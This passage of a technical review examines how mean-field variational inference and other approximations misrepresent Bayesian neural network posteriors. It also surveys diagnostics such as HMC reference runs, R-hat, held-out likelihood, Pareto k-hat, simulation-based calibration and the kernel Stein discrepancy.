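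A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) write the posterior as a mixture that gives every ordering equal weight. All the units in a layer then have the same marginal distribution, so the marginals cannot distinguish the units' roles. This is one reason HMC runs can produce similar estimates of a network's function but different estimates of its weights.

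In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. For example, w·max(0, vx) has a slope of 2 for positive x whether (v, w) is (1, 2) or (2, 1). The data fix only the product vw, so the posterior stretches along a curve. A Gaussian prior weakens this symmetry because it gives higher density to balanced weights among equivalent settings. But when Laurent and colleagues trained image classifiers with 392 weights using the corresponding penalty, the networks never reached the most balanced scaling.

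Models with more weights than the data can determine also have a translation symmetry. This symmetry produces the two-weight ridge, where raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction at (1, −1) but not at (1, 1). Translation preserves the function only at inputs like the training data, while reordering and rescaling preserve it at every input. An approximation can therefore ignore dependence due to reordering without affecting its predictions, but it needs the dependence due to translation to represent uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

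### The invariance gap

Even a harmless symmetry can cause problems during training. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, explain why by comparing two approximations, q₀ and q_mix. q₀ multiplies the prior by an independent Gaussian that replaces the likelihood. q_mix does the same after averaging that Gaussian over all the transformations that leave the true likelihood unchanged. In the two-unit network, q₀ has only one of the two peaks, while q_mix has both.

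The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the standard variational objective, the expected log-likelihood minus the KL penalty. Kurle and colleagues prove that, for reordering and translation with suitable Gaussian priors, q₀ and q_mix have the same expected log-likelihood. They differ only in the penalty:

ELBO(q_mix) − ELBO(q₀) = KL(q₀ ‖ prior) − KL(q_mix ‖ prior) = KL(q₀ ‖ q_mix)

This difference, called the invariance gap, is ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) for two well-separated peaks and can reach ln(50!) (about 148 nats) for a layer of 50 units.

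The gap disappears when q₀ equals the prior, because q_mix then equals the prior too. A constant gap would lower every candidate's score equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but this varying gap gives the standard objective an extra bias toward the prior when it is used to fit an independent Gaussian.

Kurle and colleagues work this out exactly for a regression in which every input is the same, a version of the single-line problem that Odgers and colleagues studied. The prediction is the average of K weights, f = (1/K) Σₖ wₖ, and there are N observations with noise variance σ². Each weight has prior variance K, so f has prior variance 1 for any K. As in the single-line problem, MFVI's variance at the training input approaches the prior variance of 1 as K grows, while the exact posterior variance stays at 1 / (1 + N/σ²).

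Maximising the ELBO of q_mix instead gives the true posterior, including all its correlations. The standard objective cannot reach the corresponding q₀ once K is large, because an optimal approximation must achieve at least the prior's value of the objective. Its KL divergence from the prior therefore cannot exceed the largest possible improvement in fit. In the example, with N = 10, σ² = 0.0585 and every output equal to 1, that limit is 171 nats. At the correct solution, the invariance gap alone adds 2.08 nats to the KL divergence for each weight after the first, so it exceeds the limit from 84 weights onward.

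Kurle and colleagues conclude that q₀ is good enough for prediction if its parameters are chosen using the corrected objective. This is true at the training input but not elsewhere. The table gives the variance of f in their example with 1,000 weights. The unfamiliar input has 500 entries of 1 and 500 of −1.

| Distribution over the weights | Training input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, equal to the best q_mix | 0.006 | 1 |
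| MFVI with the standard objective | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| q₀ with the corrected parameters | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Correcting the objective removes the underconfidence at the training input, but predictions with q₀ are then overconfident at the unfamiliar input, where their variance is 172 times too small. Only q_mix, which keeps the dependence between parameters, has the right level of confidence at both inputs.

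Kurle and colleagues did not test the correction on neural networks, and they had no efficient way to compute the gap for networks with several layers. Gelberg and colleagues estimated the part of the gap due to reordering by sampling random orderings during training. This part is safe to correct because reordering doesn't change the network's predictions.

They also showed that a single Gaussian fitted to two equal peaks less than about five standard deviations apart settles midway between them and is wider than either. In the two-unit network, weights near the midpoint compute nearly flat functions that fit the data badly. The resulting predictions can be too uncertain as well as inaccurate.

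Gelberg and colleagues prove that as a hidden layer widens, the distance to the nearest equivalent peak shrinks relative to the length of the weight vector. But whether a Gaussian merges two peaks depends on the distance between them measured in posterior standard deviations, so the theorem does not show that merging happens in wide networks.

Their correction brought small gains on MNIST digits. With 30 hidden units, accuracy rose from 95.43% to 95.55%, and they did not report calibration. Their estimate of the gap cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of orderings they average over. That limit is 3 nats for 20 orderings, but the true gap for 30 units can reach 75 nats. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a full correction would help.

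### Wide mean-field networks return to the prior

The return to the prior also happens in nonlinear networks. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that, as the hidden layers widen, the predictions of the optimal mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior. The conditions are:

- a fully connected network of any depth, with independent standard Gaussian priors and each layer's output divided by the square root of its width;
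- an activation function φ that is odd, meaning φ(−a) = −φ(a), and whose slope is bounded, such as tanh;
- a fixed dataset and Gaussian noise of constant variance.

A sigmoid also qualifies, because it is odd apart from a constant offset.

The proof is easiest to follow with one hidden layer of M units, f(x) = (1/√M) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i. If all the weights are independent, the mean prediction is

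E[f(x)] = (1/√M) Σᵢ E[wᵢ] E[φ(aᵢ(x))]

Because φ is odd, E[φ(aᵢ)] is zero whenever aᵢ has mean zero. To predict anything other than zero on average, the approximation must therefore move the means of both the incoming and the outgoing weights away from zero. The KL penalty is at least half the sum of the squared means, which limits how far they can move. With D inputs, the result is

|E_q[f(x)] − E_prior[f(x)]| ≤ (2/3) √((1 + ‖x‖²/D) / M) · KL(q ‖ prior)

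The KL divergence of the optimal q cannot exceed the largest possible improvement in fit, which does not grow with width. The bound on the mean prediction therefore shrinks to zero as the width M grows. If the KL divergence is 10 and ‖x‖² = D, the mean prediction is at most 0.30 with 1,000 units and 0.09 with 10,000. A similar bound forces the variance toward the prior's.

The exact posterior avoids this limit because its weights are dependent. With an odd activation function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's function unchanged. Every weight therefore has mean zero under the exact posterior, and the mean prediction comes entirely from the covariance between wᵢ and φ(aᵢ). Mean-field inference sets that covariance to zero, whereas the exact posterior keeps it and still learns from the data in its Gaussian-process limit.

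The guarantee is weak for networks of ordinary size. Coker and colleagues' upper bound on the KL divergence grows with the number of observations, N, so their results require the width to grow faster than N^(L+1), where L is the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer and 1,000 observations, that means far more than a million units.

In their experiments, the collapse came much sooner. One-layer networks with more than 1,000 units, fitted to two observations with outputs of −1 and 1, had mean predictions within about 0.01 of the prior's. Test error rose with width for tanh networks on several real and synthetic datasets, including one on the strength of concrete. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that mean-field networks with sigmoid units reverted to the prior at widths of 1,000 and 2,000.

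ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a ReLU network's mean does not converge to the prior mean as the network widens. In their other experiments, ReLU networks approached the prior on some datasets but not others, and wider networks fitted the data worse on all of them.

Huix, Majewski and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that collapse also occurs with ReLU units and in classification if the output is divided by the width rather than its square root. This is weaker evidence against mean-field inference than it looks, because with that scaling the prior over functions becomes narrower as the network widens, so even the exact posterior on a fixed dataset stays close to the prior. To prevent the collapse, they multiply the KL penalty by a factor proportional to the number of observations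 divided by the number of units, which is a form of cold posterior.

The error Coker and colleagues describe is underconfidence. Conditioning a Gaussian process on data never increases its variance, so in the infinite-width limit MFVI's predictive variance is at least as large as the exact posterior's at every input. Foong and colleagues found overconfidence between clusters in ReLU networks with 50 units per layer, where this limit does not apply.

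### Modes that compute different functions

Symmetry does not explain all the peaks of a posterior. Networks trained from different random starts usually end up far apart in weight space, and researchers have asked how much of that distance comes only from the order of the units.

In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained pairs of mean-field networks on CIFAR-10 from different initializations and averaged each pair's means and standard deviations. In wide networks, the averaged means alone still classified fairly well, but sampling weights around them sharply reduced accuracy. Averaging weakened the signal in each hidden layer but left the weight noise about the same, so the noise variance was about four times larger relative to the signal. Ryum and Kang report that Rossi, Singh and Hannagan found in 2023 that matching the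 two networks' units before averaging removes nearly all of the extra loss.

Much of the distance between solutions therefore seems to come from the reordering of hidden units. But low loss along the path between two matched networks shows only that the networks on that path are also accurate. The matched networks can still disagree on particular inputs.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study such disagreements without having to sample the whole weight space. They restrict the inner weights, meaning all those before the output layer, to a list of J candidate settings and keep a Gaussian prior on the output weights. Given candidate j, the rest of the problem is Bayesian linear regression, so the predictive distribution is exactly a mixture of Gaussians:

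p(y | x, D) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ²(x))

If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, πⱼ is proportional to the marginal likelihood of candidate j, which is the probability of the training outputs after averaging over the output weights. The variance of the prediction has two parts:

Var(y) = Σⱼ πⱼ sⱼ² + Σⱼ πⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the mixture's overall mean. A Gaussian fitted around one candidate leaves out the second part, which measures disagreement between candidates. For example, if two equally likely candidates predict −0.5 and 0.5, each with variance 0.05, the total variance is 0.30. Keeping only one of them understates it sixfold.

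In their first experiments, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates at random for a network with one hidden layer of p ReLU units. They varied p, the number of inputs d and the number of training points n. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates kept a weight above one in a million. With 100 or 1,000 inputs, the result depended on how n compared with p:

- When p is well above n, the output layer can fit the data using almost any candidate, so the data rule out few of them.
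- When n is well above p, no candidate fits well, and many fit about equally badly.
- When n and p are close, one or a few candidates often fit much better than the rest, and the predictive distribution has a single peak.

A threshold of one in a million is generous, because each candidate starts with a weight of five in a million. A high count shows that the data have not singled out one candidate, but the predictive distribution may still have few visible peaks. Fisher and Marzouk also point out that a continuous prior could fill the spaces between the peaks. Even then, a Gaussian around one good candidate would be too narrow.

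Random draws may also miss the best settings, so the researchers next constructed 1,000 candidates designed to have the same high marginal likelihood. The candidates differed by more than reordering or rescaling, and many made clearly different predictions at new inputs, even when n equalled p. The training data give no reason to prefer one such candidate over another, so any preference must come from the prior.

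With these candidates, the variance of the predictive distribution increased as n, p and d grew in proportion. One likely reason is that the number of weights, p(d + 1), grows faster than the number of data points. With 100 inputs, 170 hidden units and 70 observations, there are 245 weights per observation. Tripling all three raises this to 731, so there are more ways to fit the data.

Fisher and Marzouk conclude that "unimodal posterior approximations are overconfident". Their evidence supports this for an approximation that correctly describes one mode and leaves out the others. They did not fit MFVI or a Laplace approximation, and MFVI in a wide network can be too uncertain even though it has only one mode. They also assigned all the prior probability to the constructed candidates, so the experiment does not show how much weight a continuous Gaussian prior would give them.

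Failing to capture the disagreement between modes does not always make a network overconfident relative to the data. If the exact predictive distribution stays wide however much data arrive, it may be too wide, and Fisher and Marzouk suggest that it may be poorly calibrated. A narrower approximation could then match the outcomes better.

### The same error in the weights, different errors in the predictions

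Suppose a posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, and an approximation describes one of them perfectly. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior is ln 2, whatever the peaks represent. If the peaks are the same network with its hidden units reordered, the approximation's predictions match the exact posterior's. If they compute different functions, the approximation is overconfident wherever those functions disagree. In wide mean-field networks, by contrast, the predictions are too uncertain, even at the training data.

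Showing that a mean-field Gaussian misses dependence in the exact posterior is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that dependence errors cause overconfidence. For all but the smallest networks, it always misses some dependence, because the exact posterior is symmetric under reordering of the units. A correlation or KL divergence measured in weight space combines this harmless dependence with the dependence that matters for predictions. Matching up the units before comparing posteriors removes the effect of reordering, but not the dependence due to translation, which affects predictions only at some inputs. To find out whether the translation dependence causes overconfidence, one has to compare predictions at the inputs of interest, including inputs unlike the training data.

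## General checks on approximate posteriors

Researchers can check a prediction interval by seeing whether the outcome falls inside it. But nobody observes a model's true parameters, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, so a distribution over parameters needs indirect checks. Researchers compare it with a long sampling run, score its predictions on held-out data, or test it against the model's own equations. These checks respond to any kind of error, not only wrong dependence between weights.

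### A long HMC run as the reference

The most direct check is to run HMC on the same model for as long as possible and compare its predictions with those of the approximation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this for a 20-layer residual network on the CIFAR image datasets and a text network on IMDB film reviews, using 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips). They left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and batch normalisation because both make the likelihood hard to interpret.

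On CIFAR-10, one HMC sample required 70,248 gradient steps over the whole training set, which took about an hour. Three chains of 290 samples each, including 50 discarded from the start of each chain, required more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training of the same network.

Even a run of that size may not have converged, so the researchers compared the chains with one another using R-hat. Take M chains of N draws each and choose one quantity, such as a weight or a predicted probability. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the M chain means. Then

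σ̂² = ((N − 1)/N) W + V

R̂ = ((M + 1)/M) · σ̂²/W − (N − 1)/(MN)

If all the chains sample the same distribution, V is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. With three long chains, R̂ = 1.1 means that V is about 7.5% of W.

On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted class probabilities for test images had an R̂ below 1.1, and on IMDB 98% did. Most weights also had a small R̂, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. Symmetry alone can produce this pattern. In the two-unit network with peaks at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), two chains that stay at different peaks give R̂ ≈ 1,200 for the weights and 1 for the predictions.

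R̂ cannot show that the chains have found the exact posterior, because all of them may miss the same region. It is also nearly useless for checking dependence between weights. Suppose one chain samples the two-weight ridge with correlation −0.9 and another samples weights with the same means and variances but correlation +0.9. R̂ is 1 for both weights and for the prediction at (1, −1), even though the chains' variances for that prediction are 3.8 and 0.2, because the formula compares the chains' means but not their variances.

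### How far the approximations are from HMC

Izmailov and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of predictions over n test inputs in two ways. Agreement is the share of inputs for which both methods prefer the same class. Total variation compares the probabilities themselves:

TV = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σ_c |p̂(c | xᵢ) − p(c | xᵢ)|

where p̂ comes from HMC, p from the other method, and c runs over the classes. If HMC gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 in a two-class problem and the approximation gives it 0.99, they agree on the class and the total variation is 0.29.

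The table gives results on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at several strengths. All the networks were trained on clean images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, which shows how much difference to expect from sampling alone. SGHMC is a stochastic-gradient version of HMC, used here with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls.

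| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | TV, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | TV, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
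| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

Apart from the single network, MFVI was the furthest from HMC on both sets of images. Total variation measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so it cannot show whether MFVI was too confident. To check this, the researchers compared the entropy of the predictions, which is high when a method spreads its probability over many classes. MFVI and the ensemble were more confident than HMC on the clean test images.

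Judging the methods by the test labels gives a different ranking. Every method except the single network was underconfident, and MFVI and the ensemble were the best calibrated. The ECE values were similar, except that the single network's was worse. MFVI was overconfident relative to the HMC reference, but this made its predicted probabilities more accurate.

The linear theory predicted the opposite error for familiar inputs, where MFVI should be less certain than the exact posterior. The difference may arise because HMC visits networks that disagree with one another, while MFVI describes a single region of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that a single chain could assign the correct class a probability near 1 in some samples and near 0 in others. The ensemble, which does not treat weights as independent, was also more confident than HMC. The comparison shows that MFVI's predictive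 distribution is wrong, but not whether the cause is missing correlations, missing regions of the posterior or poor optimisation. A structured Gaussian on the same network would have helped to separate these causes, but the comparison did not include one.

For most weights, the standard deviation under HMC was close to the prior's, yet the network had clearly learned from the data. The data may mainly constrain combinations of weights, although a few well-determined weights or shifted means could also explain this.

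### Exact inference can predict worse

Approximations closer to HMC did not make better predictions on corrupted images. HMC's accuracy on these images was 70.9%, about the same as a single network's and eight points below stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that each HMC sample fits the data less well than a trained network does, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. In a smaller test on MNIST digits with strong noise, a single HMC sample had about 20% accuracy, compared with nearly 60% for a trained network. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap.

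HMC was better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images from SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853. The two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to the training images.

The study also tested whether Bayesian networks need a cold posterior. On IMDB, HMC had its best accuracy and likelihood at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared T = 1 with T = 0.1 using a stochastic-gradient sampler from earlier work. Cooling raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with data augmentation but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without it. They conclude that the benefit of cold posteriors comes largely from augmentation. These results concern sampling, so they do not rule out the separate benefit that Odgers and colleagues found for MFVI.

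### Newer reference runs

Gillis and Trappenberg still treat this study as the gold standard in 2026, but later samplers can produce a reference for small networks with much less computation. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) introduced one that starts its chains from separately trained networks. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) uses this sampler as a baseline on networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, or about 700 weights. Each of ten chains takes 50,000 tuning steps, then 10,000 sampling steps that yield 1,000 draws. An entire chain therefore takes fewer full-data gradient steps than one of Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples, although the network is far smaller.

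If the reference sampler has not converged, comparing an approximation with it can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) used HMC and MFVI to fit networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units to 500 noisy points from the curve sin(10x)x². HMC predicted the curve more accurately, but its intervals were too narrow and missed the curve more often than MFVI's did. For test points outside the range of the training data, the HMC intervals of the wide networks covered almost none of the true curve.

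Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chains mixed poorly. The prior also favoured far less observation noise than the data contained, which could narrow the intervals even under exact inference. With these chains as the reference, a wider approximation would look underconfident even if it were closer to the exact posterior.

### Why held-out likelihood does not measure posterior accuracy

When HMC takes too much computation, researchers often compare approximations by their log-likelihood on held-out data and assume that a higher score means a more accurate posterior. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this assumption fails. The paper fits a network with 50 hidden units to a gentle cubic curve, with no training points between −1 and 1. HMC's predictions were uncertain in this gap. Probabilistic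 backpropagation, a faster method that treats the weights as independent, predicted the same mean with far less uncertainty, yet its average test log-likelihood was higher, at −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC.

In the gap, the cubic happens to lie close to the predicted mean, so wide intervals there only lowered the score. Suppose the squared errors average 0.25, the exact predictive variance is 1 and the approximation's is 0.25. The average log-likelihood is then about −1.04 for the exact posterior and −0.73 for the approximation, so the approximation scores higher even though it understates the variance fourfold.

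Yao and colleagues then chose data that suited the prior better, with only two training points in the middle of the range. HMC now beat all the variational methods by a wide margin. The table shows six of the eleven methods. Coverage is the share of test outcomes inside the 95% interval, and error is the root mean squared error of the mean prediction.

| Method | Log-likelihood | Coverage | Average interval width | Error |
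|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −1.4 | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | −1.3 | 86% | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| MFVI | −41.1 | 46% | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | −26.7 | 64% | 1.47 | 1.70 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | −13.9 | 63% | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | −12.6 | 65% | 1.21 | 1.32 |

Even here the score was not a reliable guide, because stochastic gradient HMC scored slightly better than HMC even though its intervals were nearly one and a half times as wide.

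The last three methods in the table can represent correlations between weights. Yao and colleagues found that such methods did not reproduce the HMC posterior any better, probably because the exact posteriors in their tests lacked the kinds of dependence these methods are designed to capture. The three methods' intervals covered more outcomes than MFVI's despite being narrower, so the improvement came from better mean predictions.

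Held-out likelihood can also favour an approximation that is too wide. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a straight line to data whose noise grew with x, using a model that assumed constant noise. A simple variational approximation was almost identical to the exact posterior, but inflating its variance raised the held-out likelihood because wider predictions compensated for the wrong noise model. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. The approximation with the highest held-out likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99, so someone who chose it would no longer conclude that the slope differs from zero.

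They found the same pattern with SWAG when they tried several learning rates on another straight-line model. The rate with the best test score produced the worst approximation to the posterior. With ten data points, some inflated approximations scored better than the exact posterior even when the model was correct.

The test log-likelihood estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data. The exact posterior's predictions may be far from that process because the model is wrong or because there is little data. A good score is therefore evidence about overconfidence relative to the data, but not about overconfidence relative to the exact posterior. The score also cannot isolate the effect of parameter dependence, because the noise model, the prior and the mean prediction all affect it.

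### Importance weights and k-hat

Some checks need neither reference samples nor test labels, because they use the fact that the posterior density is easy to compute up to a constant. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, draw S settings of the weights from the approximation q and compute the ratio

rₛ = p(D | wₛ) p(wₛ) / q(wₛ)

for each. If q were exact, all the ratios would be equal. If q is too narrow somewhere, a few draws land where the posterior has much more density than q, and their ratios are enormous. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios and reports its shape parameter, k̂ ("k-hat"). A higher k̂ means a heavier tail.

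Yao and colleagues treat a k̂ below 0.5 as good and one between 0.5 and 0.7 as usable. The upper limit reflects how many draws are needed to correct q by weighting each draw in proportion to its ratio. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* that the number of draws needed grows in proportion to exp(k/(1 − k)²), which is about 2,400 at k = 0.7 and 10³⁹ at k = 0.9. The check itself takes little compute, because each draw needs only one pass through the training data, without gradients.

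For Gaussians, the value that k̂ estimates follows from a short calculation. Let the exact posterior have covariance S, and let q have the same mean and covariance Q. The average of rᵃ under q is finite only if a(1 − λ) < 1, where λ is the smallest value of vᵀQv / vᵀSv over all directions v. If λ is below 1, this gives

k = 1 − λ

In linear regression, λ is the worst-case ratio of approximate to exact predictive variance, which Goplerud and colleagues studied. For MFVI on the ridge, λ is 0.1, so k is 0.9. At the cut-off of k = 0.7, the approximation has 30% of the exact predictive variance at the worst-case input.

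The same formula shows that k̂ does not isolate errors in dependence. If the two weights were independent in the exact posterior and q had only a tenth of the correct variance for each, k would again be 0.9. An approximation with the ridge's correct marginals but no correlation has k = 0.47 and passes the check, although its predictive variance at (1, 1) is ten times too large. A low k̂ is therefore evidence against severe overconfidence, but the correlations may still be wrong.

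k̂ responds to the correlations that MFVI misses. When Yao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with increasingly correlated inputs, k̂ rose with the posterior correlations. The test log-likelihood also rose because the outcomes became easier to predict, which could be mistaken for a better fit. For a regression with 100 coefficients, k̂ was 0.61 after careful optimisation and 4.4 when the optimiser stopped at its default threshold. A high k̂ can therefore result from failed optimisation as well as from a poor family of distributions.

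A lower k̂ does not always mean a more accurate approximation, either. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) gives a case where the approximation with k̂ = 0.40 was less accurate than the one with k̂ = 0.55, and recommends using k̂ only to decide whether reweighting will work.

Large models cause two further problems, which pull in opposite directions:

- **False alarms.** Suppose a posterior has a million independent weights and q understates each variance by 1%. No predictive variance in a linear model is off by more than 1%, and the formula gives k = 0.01. But the small errors add up in the ratio, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of about 7. With a few thousand draws, k̂ would come out far above 0.7.
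- **Missed peaks.** If the posterior has two separate peaks and q matches one of them perfectly, every ratio is the same and k̂ gives no sign of the other. This matters only when the peaks compute different functions, as in Fisher and Marzouk's experiments.

Yao and colleagues applied the check to a cancer classifier with 7,129 gene measurements and 72 patients, and k̂ was 9.8. Researchers still use the check at about that scale. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) applies the 0.7 cut-off to regressions with 5,000 candidate predictors, where reweighting became more reliable only after the approximation was adapted to the target. These models have one layer of coefficients. For a network with millions of weights, k̂ is likely to be high whether or not the predictions are good.

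### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests an inference method on data for which the true weights are known, because the researcher made the data up. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw one setting of the weights, w̃, from the prior.
2. Simulate outputs from the model with those weights.
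3. Run the inference method on the simulated data and take L draws from its result.
4. Choose a single number to check, such as one weight, and count how many of the L draws give a smaller value than w̃ does.

Repeating the procedure many times gives a histogram of counts between 0 and L. Given the simulated data, w̃ is a draw from the exact posterior, so if the method is exact, w̃ is equally likely to take any position among the L draws. The histogram is then flat.

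The shape of the histogram shows the direction of the error. An approximation that is too narrow gives a U shape, because the true value often falls above or below nearly all the draws. One that is too wide gives a hump, and a biased one gives a slope. In linear regression, the posterior covariance does not depend on the outputs, so every simulated dataset can have the same ridge. MFVI's 95% interval for a weight then contains the true value only 61% of the time, which produces a clear U.

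Checking each weight separately does not reveal errors in the dependence between weights. If an approximation has the correct marginals for the ridge but makes the two weights independent, both histograms are flat. The theorem holds for any single number computed from the weights, including a prediction, so checking a quantity that depends on both weights can reveal the error.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, 2022) points out that a method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes simulation-based calibration, because w̃ and the L draws then come from the same distribution. Detecting this failure requires checking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the weights. Coker and colleagues proved that the predictions of wide mean-field networks with tanh units approach those of the prior.

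The main obstacle to using this check on neural networks is computing time. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bar, so a histogram with 20 bars needs about 400 complete fits. At the speed of Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, 400 chains run one after another would take 13 years. The check is more realistic for variational methods on small networks, but data simulated from a network with weights drawn at random from the prior may look nothing like the real data, and a method can work on one and fail on the other.

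*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by starting from the observed data. It draws w̃ from the fitted posterior instead of the prior, simulates new outputs from w̃, and refits the model to the observed and simulated data together. The rank of w̃ among draws from the refitted posterior should again be uniform. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, the original check missed a failure that occurred only for a small share of the parameter values the prior allows. Posterior SBC detected it when the observed data made those values likely.

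This version takes its "true" weights from the approximation under test. Säilynoja and colleagues think it very unlikely that a biased method would remain consistent after more data arrive, but the test can lose much of its power. For the ridge with a prior variance of 1.9 and all the training inputs on one line, MFVI's 95% interval contains w̃ about 91% of the time when the simulated dataset has the same inputs as the real one, compared with 61% in the original check. The true values drawn from the overconfident approximation are too close to its centre, which hides most of the overconfidence.

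One of the paper's three case studies involves neural networks, but the network performs the inference for a model of brain and behaviour, and its weights are not the parameters under test. Once trained, such a network gives a posterior for new data almost instantly, so the repeated fits take little computation. A Bayesian neural network, by contrast, must be trained again for every simulated dataset.

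### The kernel Stein discrepancy

Stochastic-gradient samplers need a different check. R-hat and similar diagnostics test whether chains have settled, but a chain with noisy gradients can settle on the wrong distribution, as *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains. A Stein discrepancy compares the draws with the posterior itself. It needs only the draws and the score, which is the gradient of the log posterior density with respect to the weights:

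sⱼ(w) = ∂/∂wⱼ [ log p(D | w) + log p(w) ]

The intractable p(D) does not depend on w, so it disappears from the gradient. For any smooth function g that does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

E[ sⱼ(w) g(w) + ∂g(w)/∂wⱼ ] = 0

when w follows the exact posterior. If the average over a set of draws is far from zero for some g, the draws have the wrong distribution.

The kernel version searches a large class of functions g at once and has a closed form. With S draws and a kernel κ, which measures the similarity of two settings of the weights, it is

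KSD = Σⱼ √[ (1/S²) Σₐ Σ_b κⱼ(wₐ, w_b) ]

κⱼ(w, w′) = sⱼ(w) sⱼ(w′) κ + sⱼ(w) ∂κ/∂w′ⱼ + sⱼ(w′) ∂κ/∂wⱼ + ∂²κ/∂wⱼ∂w′ⱼ

The result is one number, which approaches zero for exact draws as the sample grows. *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (2017) shows that, with three or more parameters, the kernels researchers had recommended until then can fail to detect that a sample is not converging to its target. A kernel that falls off slowly with distance, such as κ = (c² + ‖w − w′‖²)^β with β between −1 and 0, avoids this failure.

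The Stein discrepancy is useful for choosing a sampler's step size. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021) compares it with effective sample size, a standard measure of how many independent draws a chain is equivalent to. Effective sample size ignores bias, and using it led to a step size so large that the draws were much too spread out. Using the Stein discrepancy led to a smaller step size and a better approximation.

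The kernel discrepancy also responds to dependence. On the ridge, we can test each weight's score on draws from MFVI, using g(w) = w₁ or g(w) = w₂. Testing a weight's score with the weight itself gives exactly zero, because MFVI matches the conditional variances. Testing it with the other weight gives −0.9, entirely because of the missing correlation. But the kernel discrepancy combines such errors with those from wrong means and variances, so a large value can come from any of them. It also has no sign to distinguish draws that are too narrow from draws that are too wide.

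The computation needed for the Stein discrepancy grows with the square of the number of draws, and each draw needs a gradient over the full dataset. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes a version that replaces the full gradient with one from a random subset of the data, and applies it to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics on a logistic regression. The sampler's bias there was negligible compared with the error from the limited number of draws. *Stochastic Gradient Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) also uses logistic regression to compare samplers by their Stein discrepancy.

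Neural networks are harder to check this way. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of draws are about the same distance apart, so a kernel based on distance barely distinguishes them. Like k̂, the discrepancy can also fail to detect missed peaks. Near a well-separated peak, the peak's share of the posterior probability only adds a constant to the log density, and taking the gradient removes it. Draws that describe one peak correctly can therefore have a discrepancy close to zero even if most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere.

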